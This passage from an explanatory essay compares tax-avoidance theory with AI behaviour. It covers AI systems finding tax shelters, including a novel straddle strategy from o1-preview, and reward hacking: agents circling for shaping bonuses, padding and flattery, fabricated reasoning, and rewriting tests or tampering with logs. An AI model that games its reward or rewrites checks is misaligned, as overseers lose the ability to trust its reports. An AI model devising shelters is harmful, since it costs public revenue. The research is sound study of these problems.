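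New Zealand adopted a broader repair in the mid-1980s. Its accrual rules cover most "financial arrangements", including bonds, loans, foreign-currency debts and many deferred payments for property, but not ordinary shares. Borrowers and lenders generally spread the expected return over the life of the arrangement at a constant yield. When the arrangement ends, a final adjustment accounts for any gain or loss that the yearly figures left out.

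An investor who sold the ten-year bond for $424.10 would therefore owe ordinary income tax on the full profit of $154.40, even though New Zealand has no general capital gains tax. Under the American rules of 1982, the $116.60 that came from the fall in interest rates would normally have been a capital gain. The New Zealand rules largely ended conversion on debt as well as limiting deferral. They let people with small holdings report income when they receive it, which is simpler but allows some deferral. Because long-term gains on shares usually escape tax in New Zealand, investors still get a tax advantage from holding shares instead of debt.

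### How far to close the gaps

Measuring everyone's economic income exactly would cost far too much, so legislators have to choose which mismatches to remove. Weisbach argued in a 2002 article that tax shelters are unintended gaps in the tax base. Closing a gap reduces the effort people waste moving income into it, but makes the tax more expensive to administer. Legislators should therefore keep closing gaps until the benefit of closing the next one equals the added cost. On this view, it does not matter whether a transaction looks artificial or whether the taxpayer had a bad motive.

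The elasticity of taxable income is the percentage by which reported income falls when people keep 1 percent less of each extra dollar. In a 2002 paper, Joel Slemrod and Wojciech Kopczuk pointed out that this elasticity depends on the law as well as on people's preferences, because people react more strongly to a tax when they have more untaxed alternatives. Many economists had treated it as a fixed feature of preferences.

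In one model, people divide their spending among many goods and the government decides which ones to tax. If taxed goods make up a share *γ* of spending, the elasticity is 1 − *γ*, after adjusting for the tax making people poorer. Extending the tax from 60 to 80 percent of spending would cut the elasticity from 0.4 to 0.2.

The model also gives a limit on what the government should pay to widen the base. For each extra dollar of spending it covers, the added administrative cost should be no more than

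*t* + (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *t*),

where *t* is the tax rate. This comes to about 5 cents at a 30 percent rate and 15 cents at 50 percent. If people spend $1 billion on some untaxed good, bringing it into the base is worth up to $50 million a year in administrative costs at the lower rate and about $150 million at the higher one. The amounts depend on the model's simple assumptions about spending, but the general point is that repairs become more valuable as tax rates rise.

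The model also suggests that a government that sees a strong response to its tax may conclude that it should cut rates, even though widening the base would weaken the response and might justify higher rates. Kopczuk (2003), in *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, tested part of this argument with American tax returns from the 1980s. He found that people's response to tax rates depended on the deductions available to them. He estimated that the 1986 reform reduced the marginal cost of collecting a dollar of revenue by 2 cents, and that the broader base accounted for about half of that reduction.

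Bond prices also suggest that the reform reduced tax distortions. *Are There Tax Effects in the Relative Pricing of U.S. Government Bonds?* (Green and Oedegaard, 1997) estimated the tax rate that would explain price differences between Treasury bonds. That rate was clearly positive in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but close to zero after 1986.

### When a narrow rule is enough

Whether a patch works depends on how much it costs to get around. Suppose a taxpayer with a 37 percent rate pays $50,000 to shelter $1 million of income, saving $370,000 in tax. Congress outlaws the transaction, and the closest substitute costs $200,000. The taxpayer is still $170,000 ahead, and the Treasury still loses $370,000. The patch has only added $150,000 in fees and other costs. If the closest substitute cost $400,000, the taxpayer would pay the tax.

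Yin (2001), in *Getting Serious about Corporate Tax Shelters*, describes a tax avoidance game in which Congress repeatedly patches the rules and taxpayers switch to other shelters. He found that Congress played this game throughout the 1970s and early 1980s with no perceptible effect on the amount of sheltering. Many of the old rules, such as the at-risk rule, stayed in the law long after they had stopped being useful.

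Weisbach (2001), in *The Failure of Disclosure as an Approach to Shelters*, adds that regularly shutting down shelters creates demand for new ones. He also describes shelters that courts upheld until Congress intervened. In a 1953 case, a company gave its shareholders preferred shares tax-free, and two days later they sold nearly all of them to insurance companies. The company was expected to buy the shares back within seven years. The shareholders had in effect received a dividend but reported a capital gain, and the court allowed it.

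David Schizer argued in 2001 that a patch can succeed if frictions prevent taxpayers from using a close substitute. He compared the constructive-sale rule for shares with a similar 1999 rule on hedge funds. Investors had been signing bank contracts that paid the same return as a hedge fund so they could report long-term gains instead of the fund's short-term income. The 1999 rule largely removed this advantage for contracts that closely tracked a fund.

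An investor could try to avoid either the constructive-sale rule or the hedge fund rule by using options that leave some of the risk or return out of the contract. A bank that sells such options on listed shares can protect itself by trading the shares every day. It can't easily do this with a hedge fund, which limits when investors can enter or leave. Schizer therefore expected the hedge fund rule to be much harder to avoid than the constructive-sale rule. But such frictions can weaken, as they did for the wash-sale rule when exchange-traded funds appeared.

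A patch can also succeed by covering almost every substitute. Yin credits the 1986 rule on losses from businesses that investors did not help run with reducing individuals' use of tax shelters. The losses that individuals reported from partnerships and small corporations grew by 526 percent between 1975 and 1986, then fell by 22 percent over the next 11 years, while income from the same kinds of business quadrupled. Yin notes that shelters did not return when tax rates rose again and Congress restored the lower rate on capital gains, which suggests that the loss rule mattered more than Samwick believed. But the slower depreciation of buildings also remained in force and may deserve some of the credit. The loss rule did not apply to public corporations, which could still use artificial losses to reduce tax on their profits. By 2000 many tax experts thought corporate shelters were growing quickly,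 although Yin considered the statistical evidence thin.

Yin suggested taxing public corporations on the profits they report to shareholders, with adjustments for incentives that Congress wanted to keep. Managers usually want to report high profits, and Weisbach observed that most corporate shelters therefore produced losses for tax purposes but not in the company's published accounts. Congress partly adopted this idea in 2022 with a 15 percent minimum tax on the reported profits of very large companies. But the tax gives managers a reason to report lower profits, which could make company accounts less useful to investors.

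### Valuation, incentives and new boundaries

Constant-yield accrual avoids the valuation problem when investors pay cash for a bond, because the price determines the yield. The problem returns when a buyer pays for land with a note. In 1984 Congress extended the discount rules to many such sales, as the New York State Bar Association Tax Section explains. Suppose a buyer who would have to pay 14 percent on an ordinary loan promises to pay $1,000 in ten years, with no stated interest. The buyer is really paying $270 for the land and $730 in interest.

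The law uses an interest rate based on Treasury bonds to avoid appraising the land or the buyer's credit. If that rate is 10 percent, the sale price for tax purposes is $386, and $116 of interest counts as part of the price. The seller may pay tax on that $116 at the lower capital gains rate. This mismatch is probably smaller than the one the parties could create if they chose the interest rate themselves.

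Taxing income as it accrues can also leave people short of cash. An investor taxed at 50 percent would owe $19 in the first year on a bond that pays nothing for ten years. The investor could sell part of a bond holding to pay the tax, but the owner of a family firm may have nothing to sell except the firm. Retrospective taxation avoids this problem because the tax is not due until the asset is sold.

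Legislatures may also want the mismatch. Congress exempts the interest on municipal bonds to help cities borrow cheaply. Ending the exemption would remove the tax advantage of borrowing to buy these bonds and deducting the interest on the loan, but it would also end the subsidy. Congress instead denies the deduction, a rule that is hard to enforce because money is interchangeable. A homeowner with spare cash can buy municipal bonds instead of paying off a mortgage, and usually still deduct the mortgage interest.

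A further objection comes from the theory of the second best. If one distortion has to remain, removing another can make matters worse. Suppose $100 invested in a bond earns $10, and $100 invested in a contract outside the bond rules earns $8. At first the effective tax rate on both is 25 percent. Investors prefer the bond because they keep $7.50 instead of $6, and the Treasury collects $2.50.

Congress then repairs the taxation of bonds, raising the effective rate on them to 50 percent. Investors would keep only $5 from the bond, so they switch to the contract, which leaves them $6 after tax. The Treasury collects $2 instead of $2.50, and the contract earns $2 less before tax than the bond did. If the contract earned only $6 before tax, investors would keep $4.50 from it, so they would stay with the bond and the Treasury's revenue would double to $5. A repair, like a patch, therefore depends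 on frictions that keep investors from switching to assets it doesn't cover.

The 1986 reform created such a boundary. It cut the top rate on individuals below the rate on corporations, and many businesses responded by electing to have their profits taxed on their owners' returns, a shift Kopczuk describes as massive. Some of the increase in individuals' reported income therefore came with a loss of corporate tax revenue. This weakens Kopczuk's 2003 estimate of the reform's benefits, because he used only personal tax returns. Norway's 2006 reform had a similar side effect, since it gave owners more reason to consume through their companies.

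These examples favour repairing a whole group of close substitutes together. The New Zealand rules did this for debt more fully than the American ones. Extending a repair to shares is fairly easy if they have a market price, but much harder without one. If the law cannot measure the next asset well, a patch on the few transactions people can carry out cheaply may do less damage than a repair that stops in the wrong place.

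### General anti-abuse doctrines

Courts provide a third kind of response when they reject a tax saving even though the taxpayer followed the wording of the law. Graber's *Can the Battle Be Won?* describes two related tests that American judges have developed to decide whether a transaction had any economic substance apart from its tax effects and whether the taxpayer had a business purpose. These tests can stop transactions that nobody foresaw, but their results are hard to predict. Weisbach wanted a stronger general doctrine because courts had accepted so many artificial transactions. Yin feared that large companies would exploit the uncertainty, since they have more resources than the government. Graber opposed writing the tests into law and preferred to require companies to disclose suspicious deals.

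The computer maker Compaq tested the doctrine with a trade in 1992. It bought shares in Royal Dutch Petroleum that carried the right to a $22 million dividend, and sold them back to the seller within about an hour for $19 million less. After $3 million in Dutch tax and $1.5 million in costs, Compaq had lost $1.5 million. But it claimed a credit for the Dutch tax against its American tax, which by Yin's calculation would have turned the loss into a gain of about $1 million. The Tax Court rejected the credit in 1999. An appeal court reversed that in 2001, reasoning that the Dutch tax was not a cost of the trade, so Compaq had made a profit before tax.

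Congress wrote the economic substance test into the tax code in 2010. Where the test applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose apart from its effect on federal income tax. Congress also told the Treasury to write regulations that count foreign taxes as costs in appropriate cases. Counting them that way would turn Compaq's pre-tax profit back into a loss.

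## AI systems that search for tax savings

Stiglitz worked out the three sources of avoidance by reasoning about what a rational investor would do. Programs that search for tax savings offer another way to test his theory, because they may find the same opportunities without being given the theory, or find others it doesn't cover.

### Simulated workers with uneven incomes

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained four simulated workers by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. Their reward rose with income after tax and fell with effort. Each run had ten tax periods. At the start of each period another program, the planner, set the rates for seven income brackets, and at the end the workers shared the tax revenue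 equally.

The workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes from one period to the next. In the published example, the most skilled worker paid less tax than if the same total income had been spread evenly. Workers could shift income easily because materials earned them nothing until they sold them or built with them. Zheng and colleagues report the pattern under both the planner's schedule and one based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Both schedules taxed some high incomes at lower rates than lower incomes.

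Suppose the tax is 40 percent on the first 50 of income in a year and 20 percent on anything above that. A worker who earns 50 in each of two years pays 20 each year, or 40 in total. A worker who earns nothing in one year and 100 in the other pays 20 on the first 50 and 10 on the rest, or 30 in total. Moving an amount *d* from one year to the other saves 0.2*d*, the difference between the two rates times the amount moved. This is the same calculation as for the woman who gave her brother bonds, with two years in place of two people.

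The saving comes from applying a non-linear schedule to each year separately, not from deferral. It would exist at a zero interest rate and is just as large if the worker earns the 100 first. A progressive schedule has the same defect but rewards steady earnings instead. If the rates were 20 percent on the first 50 and 40 percent above that, the tax over the two years would be 20 on steady earnings and 30 on uneven earnings.

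In 1939, William Vickrey proposed a remedy, taxing people on their average income over many years, ideally over a lifetime. Each year the authorities would calculate the tax on a person's total income to date as if the person had earned it evenly, then subtract the tax already paid, with interest.

| Income in years 1 and 2 | 40% then 20%, taxed yearly | 40% then 20%, averaged | 20% then 40%, taxed yearly | 20% then 40%, averaged |
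|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 and 100 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 and 0 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

(Total tax over the two years, ignoring interest.)

Averaging removes the gain from uneven incomes under either schedule. The tax can be awkward to collect, because under the first schedule a worker who earned 100 and then nothing would still owe another 10 in the second year. Averaging also leaves differences in tax rates between people, so a family could still save by moving income to the member with the lowest rate. In the simulation, the planner could change the rates every period, so averaging would have worked only with one schedule for the whole run.

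The planner controlled only the rates, so it could not introduce averaging. It could have ended the gains from alternating by setting a single flat rate, but its reward was equality multiplied by output and did not depend on preventing avoidance. Its schedule scored 16 percent higher on that measure than Saez's, despite the alternating incomes. Legislators may also reasonably tolerate some avoidance if removing it would mean giving up something they value more.

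A later version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) says that analytical models of taxation do not capture this behaviour. That is true of models with a single tax period, such as Saez's, but Vickrey had already analysed the underlying problem. The experiment is a narrow test of Stiglitz's theory, because the simulated tax had no realization rule and only one kind of income, so the workers had little to exploit except the rate schedule.

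### Searching company tax law as code

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) object that simulations like the AI Economist leave out clever legal strategies. They translated about a dozen sources of company and tax law into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and had a program search for ways to organize a multinational company. The company starts in the United States with a patent. It can set up subsidiaries there and in Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Bermuda, license the patent to them, and transfer ownership of the patent once. A licensee can pay up to 90 percent of its revenue to the patent's owner.

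The program compared structures by their profit after tax and set-up costs. Fratrič and colleagues then looked only at those that did business in all four countries other than Bermuda, which they treated purely as a tax haven. These structures all had sales of $1.13 billion, so ideally their after-tax profits would have been nearly equal. Instead, when ranked by profit, the structures fell into distinct groups with sharp drops between them. This method detects a mismatch directly, without anyone having to decide in advance which of Stiglitz's sources is involved.

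The most profitable group used each of two Dutch tax provisions almost three times per structure on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. A second program then identified what the profitable structures had in common. In these structures, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the companies that made the sales. This arrangement is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used to avoid billions of dollars in tax between about 2000 and 2020.

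Much of the saving is arbitrage across taxpayers owned by the same group. In the model, the German subsidiary earns $300 million and can pay $270 million of it in royalties. At a 30 percent tax rate, the royalties reduce its German tax from $90 million to $9 million. They pass through the Netherlands to a company that Ireland regarded as foreign and Bermuda did not tax. In practice, the scheme also relied on deferral, because until 2017 the United States generally taxed such profits only when they were repatriated.

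The search rediscovered a famous scheme, but the researchers had chosen the laws and actions with that scheme in mind, so the result does not show that the method would find an unknown one. Turning legal conditions into code is also a bottleneck. Fratrič and colleagues found that even the larger language models they tried did not do this reliably enough. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) had a similar result with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which found a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods. Checking rules written in Prolog was more reliable.

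Legislators could use the common structure to write a rule prohibiting the scheme, though Fratrič and colleagues warn that such rules can also catch legitimate businesses. The rule would be a patch, because it would remove the most profitable group of structures but leave the next group, which would still be more profitable than the rest. A repair would bring the profits of all the structures closer together. Legislators could therefore rerun the search with a proposed law in place to check whether it closes the mismatch or only blocks its best-known use.

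### Is legal cleverness a fourth source?

Most tax law exists only as text. A 2022 article in *Tax Notes* by Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed software, Shelter Check, that would read bills, regulations and draft court opinions and warn officials about new avoidance opportunities. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), by the same researchers, tested how close language models were to doing this.

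Blair-Stanek and colleagues assembled 36 known American tax strategies. For each one, they set out the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's starting position and goals, the steps, and an analysis of why the steps might work. Each strategy took at least nine hours of a tax lawyer's time. They then sorted the strategies by Stiglitz's three sources. Ten relied on deferral, five on arbitrage between taxpayers, and none on differences in tax rates between kinds of income. They put the remaining 21 in a new category, legal cleverness, in which the taxpayer uses the wording of the law to avoid tax entirely. They suggest that Stiglitz probably did not consider this category because economic models handle it poorly.

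On this count, Stiglitz's theory covers only 15 of the 36 strategies, but the sample is a poor guide to how common each source is. Twenty-nine of the strategies come from the IRS's public list of schemes it considers abusive. The IRS has no reason to list a lawful choice such as holding shares for more than a year to get the lower rate, or keeping them until death. No strategy is labeled as conversion, probably because of this selection, since all three derivative trades in the Treasury's 2026 notice rely on it. The dataset also excludes schemes based on uncertain valuations, gives each strategy a single label even if it combines several sources, and counts a minor scheme the same as one that cost billions.

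Some textual tricks also rest on a mismatch, such as counting the same loss twice. Suppose an investor paid $100 for an asset that is now worth $20, and exchanges it for all the shares of a new company. Before Congress tightened the American rules in 2004, the shares and the asset could both keep a tax cost of $100. The investor could sell the shares at a loss of $80, and the company could sell the asset at another loss of $80. Together they could report losses of $160, although the asset had lost only $80 in value.

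This trick would work at a zero interest rate and a single tax rate for everyone, so none of Stiglitz's three sources explains it. But it violates one of Samuelson's conditions, that deductions should match the true fall in value. Lawmakers can fix this by letting only one of the two keep the high tax cost.

Other strategies fit more than one category. In one strategy from the dataset, a foreigner owns an asset with the same cost and value as in the example above. After the asset passes through trusts, an American taxpayer claims the $80 loss. This is arbitrage across taxpayers, because the loss moves from someone who may have no US tax to reduce to someone who does. But it also depends on a technical rule about the tax cost of property in a trust.

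Calling every successful trick a mismatch would make the theory true by definition, because any trick that works leaves some income taxed less than equivalent income. Stiglitz's sources are useful because they let economists predict, from tax rates and timing rules, where people will try to save tax. Economists cannot predict drafting errors that way. Two of the 36 strategies exploited widely publicized flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax act, and the only way to find such flaws is to read the text closely. Clever legal strategies therefore seem to exploit accidents of wording that economic theory cannot foresee, as well as errors in measuring income.

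### How well the models did

Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked four models whether each strategy would achieve its goals, then replaced one step so that the strategy would certainly fail, and asked again. Here, a "correct" strategy works under the law, while a "viable" one has a reasonable legal basis, which in the United States can be enough to avoid penalties if the taxpayer discloses it.

| Model | Known strategies judged viable | Known strategies judged correct | Broken strategies judged viable |
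|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 22 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 26 | 31 |

(Each figure is out of 36. The models did not see the expert's analysis.)

The middle column does not measure accuracy, because many known strategies would probably fail in court. The last column should contain only zeros, but even o3, the best of the four, accepted a third of the broken strategies. The error rate on new material may be higher, because the researchers had already reworded the broken steps to rule out unwarranted assumptions the models were making.

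Such errors matter a great deal to a tax agency that wants to screen thousands of ideas. Suppose one idea in 100 would work. A screen with o3's error rates would almost certainly pass that idea, but it would also pass about 33 of the 99 bad ones, and a tax lawyer would have to examine them all.

The models were also only moderately good at inventing strategies. When asked to fill in a missing step, they gave an answer equivalent to the original at most slightly more than half the time. In a harder test, two earlier models received the legal texts, starting position and goals of each known strategy, but none of its steps. An expert gave the top grade to 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A strategy could get the top grade without matching the original, and most differed from it. But the prompts contained only the relevant passages of law,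 which removed much of the work of searching hundreds of thousands of pages.

### A new strategy from o1-preview

One of the strategies from o1-preview appears to be new. The prompt for it was based on a known scheme that combined straddles with a common trust fund, a pool in which several participants invest together and report their shares of its gains and losses. In the model's version, the fund holds a straddle and closes the losing side while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. The other participants then put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning side, and most of the taxable gain goes to the other participants.

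The usual straddle postpones a gain into the next year, which section 1092 is meant to prevent. Here the fund reports the gain and the loss in the same year, leaving no gain to postpone. The taxpayer saves because most of the loss goes to him or her and most of the gain goes to other participants. As in Stiglitz's gold trade, the group benefits only if the participants who receive the gain pay less tax on it than the taxpayer saves. The saving therefore comes mainly from arbitrage across taxpayers rather than deferral. Some deferral may remain if the taxpayer's net loss also lowers the tax cost of the investment in the fund, because that would increase the gain when the taxpayer leaves the fund.

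Stiglitz's theory would predict that avoidance responds to a patch in this way. Section 1092 blocks one use of a straddle, but people still have different tax rates. The model was not instructed to look for such a difference, but its goal was to reduce tax, and the text it had restricted the more obvious method.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources and found no earlier description of the strategy. They think it unlikely that the model had seen it in private tax advice, which advisers guard closely. The strategy received the top grade, which meant only that it worked under the legal texts in the prompt. In the Tax Notes article *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) say the strategy would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would probably have to report it to the IRS. They still regard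 it as a warning about the risk that AI poses to tax revenue.

### Newer models and cheaper search

All of these models are old by late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Shelter Check tests on current ones, so the results above are probably a lower limit on what AI can now do. The closest recent evidence is Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which gives AI agents 193 research questions, mostly about American corporate tax, and lets them search for and read legal sources. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 77.6 percent, which includes partial credit. It answered 49.2 percent of the questions completely correctly, and no other model answered more.

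The same model scored 88 percent on calculations but 73 percent on forms and filings. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 had the best score on audits, penalties and deciding which rulings apply, at 71 percent. A shelter designer's work is closer to weighing conflicting legal authorities than to calculating a tax bill. But the benchmark tests whether agents can apply the law to a stated problem, not whether they can find weaknesses in it, so the scores are only indirect evidence of their ability to find shelters.

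*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) found that AI models that calculate taxes accurately can still overlook contradictions in the facts. Of six models given tax calculations based on an American benchmark, four came within 10 percent of the right answer in 89 to 97 percent of cases. The researchers then added a contradictory fact, for example that a married couple filed both jointly and separately. The same four models gave the original answer despite the conflict 63 to 76 percent of the time. When asked only to check the facts, they detected 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions. A separate checking step could similarly help a search for tax strategies, although a contradiction between two stated facts is much easier to spot than a flaw in a plausible legal argument.

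Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, expects that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do. If so, patching loopholes could become less effective, because substitute shelters would take less expert time to devise and so cost less. Specialist tax lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, while the leading model on Tax Agent Bench cost about $13 per question.

But much of the cost would remain. A taxpayer may still need a legal opinion, a bank willing to take the other side of the trade, and enough money to cover a possible loss in court. Cheaper search would therefore mainly weaken patches that work only because few people know a way around them. It would have less effect on a rule such as the one on hedge-fund contracts, which is hard to get around because banks cannot easily hedge the substitute.

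Tax authorities can use the same tools, and could do so before a law takes effect. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 strategies with researchers at the IRS but published only five, partly to keep the rest out of future models' training data and partly because the full set could help people design new tax shelters.

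## Whether reward functions are exploitable for similar reasons

The simulated workers in the AI Economist learned to alternate their incomes because their training rewarded income after tax. Reinforcement learning relies on a reward function, a rule that scores what a program does, and designers can get this rule wrong much as legislators can get a tax base wrong. Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward in ways the designers did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one of them, a program sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. These anecdotes cover many kinds of system but do not explain which rewards are vulnerable.

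### Counting progress but not retreat

The closest formal parallel with tax is an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

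Suppose a track joins three points, A, B and C, in a loop, with A farthest from the goal and C nearest. The designer pays a bonus of 3 for moving from A to B or from B to C, and nothing for moving from C back to A, so each lap earns 6. If reaching the goal pays 100 and ends the ride, an agent with time for 17 laps earns more by circling than by going straight to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a bonus must take to avoid this. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays

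*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

for a move from *s* to *s*′. The discount factor γ is the present value of one unit of reward that arrives a move later. The table uses potentials of 0 at A, 3 at B and 6 at C.

| Move | Bonus for progress only | Φ(new) − Φ(old) | 0.9Φ(new) − Φ(old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| C to A | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Value of a lap from A if γ = 1 | 6 | 0 | not applicable |
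| Value of a lap from A if γ = 0.9 | 5.70 | 0.84 | 0 |

Without discounting, the agent gains 3 twice and then loses 6, so a lap earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives the rewards in the last column, and the lap's discounted total is again 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0.

If the designer leaves the discount factor γ out of the formula, the agent gains 0.84 (third column). The bonuses and the loss still add up to zero, but the agent gains because the loss comes last, just as a taxpayer gains by deferring tax. Including γ has the same effect as charging interest on postponed tax. According to *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), designers sometimes leave γ out.

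Over any path of *n* moves, the discounted bonuses add up to γ<sup>*n*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, leaving −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on where the agent starts. The bonus therefore cannot change which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best.

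Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Designers who know their environment can make more changes without this risk. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every change that preserves the best policies in a given task.

Marking to market has a similar structure, because the taxes on yearly changes in value add up to a tax on the overall change. The realization rule let straddle investors report a loss without the matching gain, just as the bicycle reward gave credit for moving toward the goal but no penalty for moving away. Samuelson's theorem is an even closer parallel. Under his tax, an asset's value is the same at any tax rate, much as a potential-based bonus leaves the ranking of policies unchanged whatever potentials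 the designer picks.

Basing the bonus on a potential removes the incentive to repeat any loop, whereas an agent penalized only for riding in circles might switch to figures of eight. Parr describes a similar flaw in robot soccer, where a bonus for touching the ball can lead a robot to vibrate against it instead of trying to score. If the robot had to give the bonus back whenever it lost contact, it would gain nothing by repeating any pattern of touches. But the theorem assumes the original reward is correct, so it prevents added rewards from distorting the goal but does not fix a badly chosen goal.

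### How rarely a proxy is safe

Often the whole reward is a proxy, or stand-in, for what the designers want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another while the true reward ranks them in the opposite order.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks that above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth twice as much to the owner. If it gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. Rewarding every room equally is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

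Even the safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the true reward and the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. Another robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. It averages 1.5 on the true reward but only 0.5 on the proxy, so the owner is better off with this robot even though the first scores higher on the proxy.

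Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent can choose among all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Randomizing lets the agent vary those frequencies smoothly, and unless the two sets of weights are equivalent, some small change will raise one sum and lower the other. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. If the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, however, there is always at least one imperfect but useful proxy that is unhackable.

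Investors in Stiglitz's perfect market can vary their holdings with comparable freedom. In both settings, preventing exploitation requires limits on what the agent or investor can do. In tax, frictions impose these limits. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the available policies, control how strongly training optimizes the reward, or avoid optimizing rewards at all.

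The paper that proposes this definition acknowledges that it is very strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, though no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash up. Hackable rewards also don't always lead to hacking. In an earlier study by Pan and colleagues, training on hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a looser definition. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations an existing policy encounters, and counts training as hacking only if it leaves the agent worse than that policy.

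### Matching the sources

None of these works sorts reward hacking by Stiglitz's three sources, so the matches below are conjectures, not findings from the literature.

Tax deferral corresponds to delayed penalties. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that gains 1 now and loses 1 after *n* moves has a net gain of 1 − γ<sup>*n*</sup> in present value, which is 0.63 if γ is 0.99 and the delay is 100 moves. A penalty that would arrive after the training episode ends never counts, much as step-up at death cancels a postponed tax. For example, a coding agent rewarded when a program passes its tests is not penalized if the program fails a month later. But if the designer cares less about later harm, an agent that postpones harm is doing what the designer wants.

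Conversion corresponds to scoring equally good behaviours differently. If a grader gives a long answer 8 points and an equally useful short one 6, padding earns 2 points, just as Norwegian owners gained by relabelling wages as dividends. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., April 2026) describes exploiting superficial features such as length and flattery as the most common form of reward hacking. It also emphasizes the opposite error, in which a grader gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. The two errors are connected, because a fabricated proof that scores as high as a valid one also scores higher than a blank page, even though it is worth no more.

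The equivalent of arbitrage across taxpayers would require several agents or graders with different standards. Suppose two agents share their rewards, and one loses 5 points for a careless change to some software while the other loses 1. If the second agent makes the first one's careless changes, the pair loses 4 fewer points per change, but the software is no safer. In practice, this is the weakest match between tax avoidance and reward exploitation, because one agent with one grader has no other agent to trade with.

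The bicycle example fits none of Stiglitz's three sources of tax avoidance. Circling earns reward even without discounting, and it involves only one agent and one kind of reward. The closest tax equivalent is counting the same loss twice, which also falls outside the three sources. Tampering with the reward itself does not fit well either, because it resembles evasion more than avoidance.

Wang and colleagues propose three causes of exploitable reward functions. Objective compression is the loss of information when designers reduce many aims to one score, and it resembles the gap between taxable and economic income. Optimization amplification is the way training pushes a model towards behaviour that the score measures badly. It resembles the effort people put into avoidance when tax rates are high and advice is cheap. Co-adaptation means that the model and its grader keep adjusting to each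 other and may settle on shared blind spots, which has something in common with the repeated game of patches and new shelters that Yin described.

The survey also sorts exploits by what they target:

| Target | Example from the survey | Nearest tax counterpart (conjectural) |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Padding and flattery | Relabelling income as a lightly taxed type |
| The model's reasoning | A correct answer with fabricated reasoning | A transaction with the required form but no substance |
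| The grader | Playing to the biases of an AI judge | Exploiting the way officials value an asset |
| The environment | Rewriting tests or tampering with logs | Evasion |

This theory is less specific than Stiglitz's, because knowing that a score leaves out information does not identify which omission a model will exploit.

### Patches in 72 simulated rule systems

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested patches directly using SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations, including one on international tax, without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. Twenty contain loopholes planted for the experiment, and the other 20 place those same loopholes in invented worlds.

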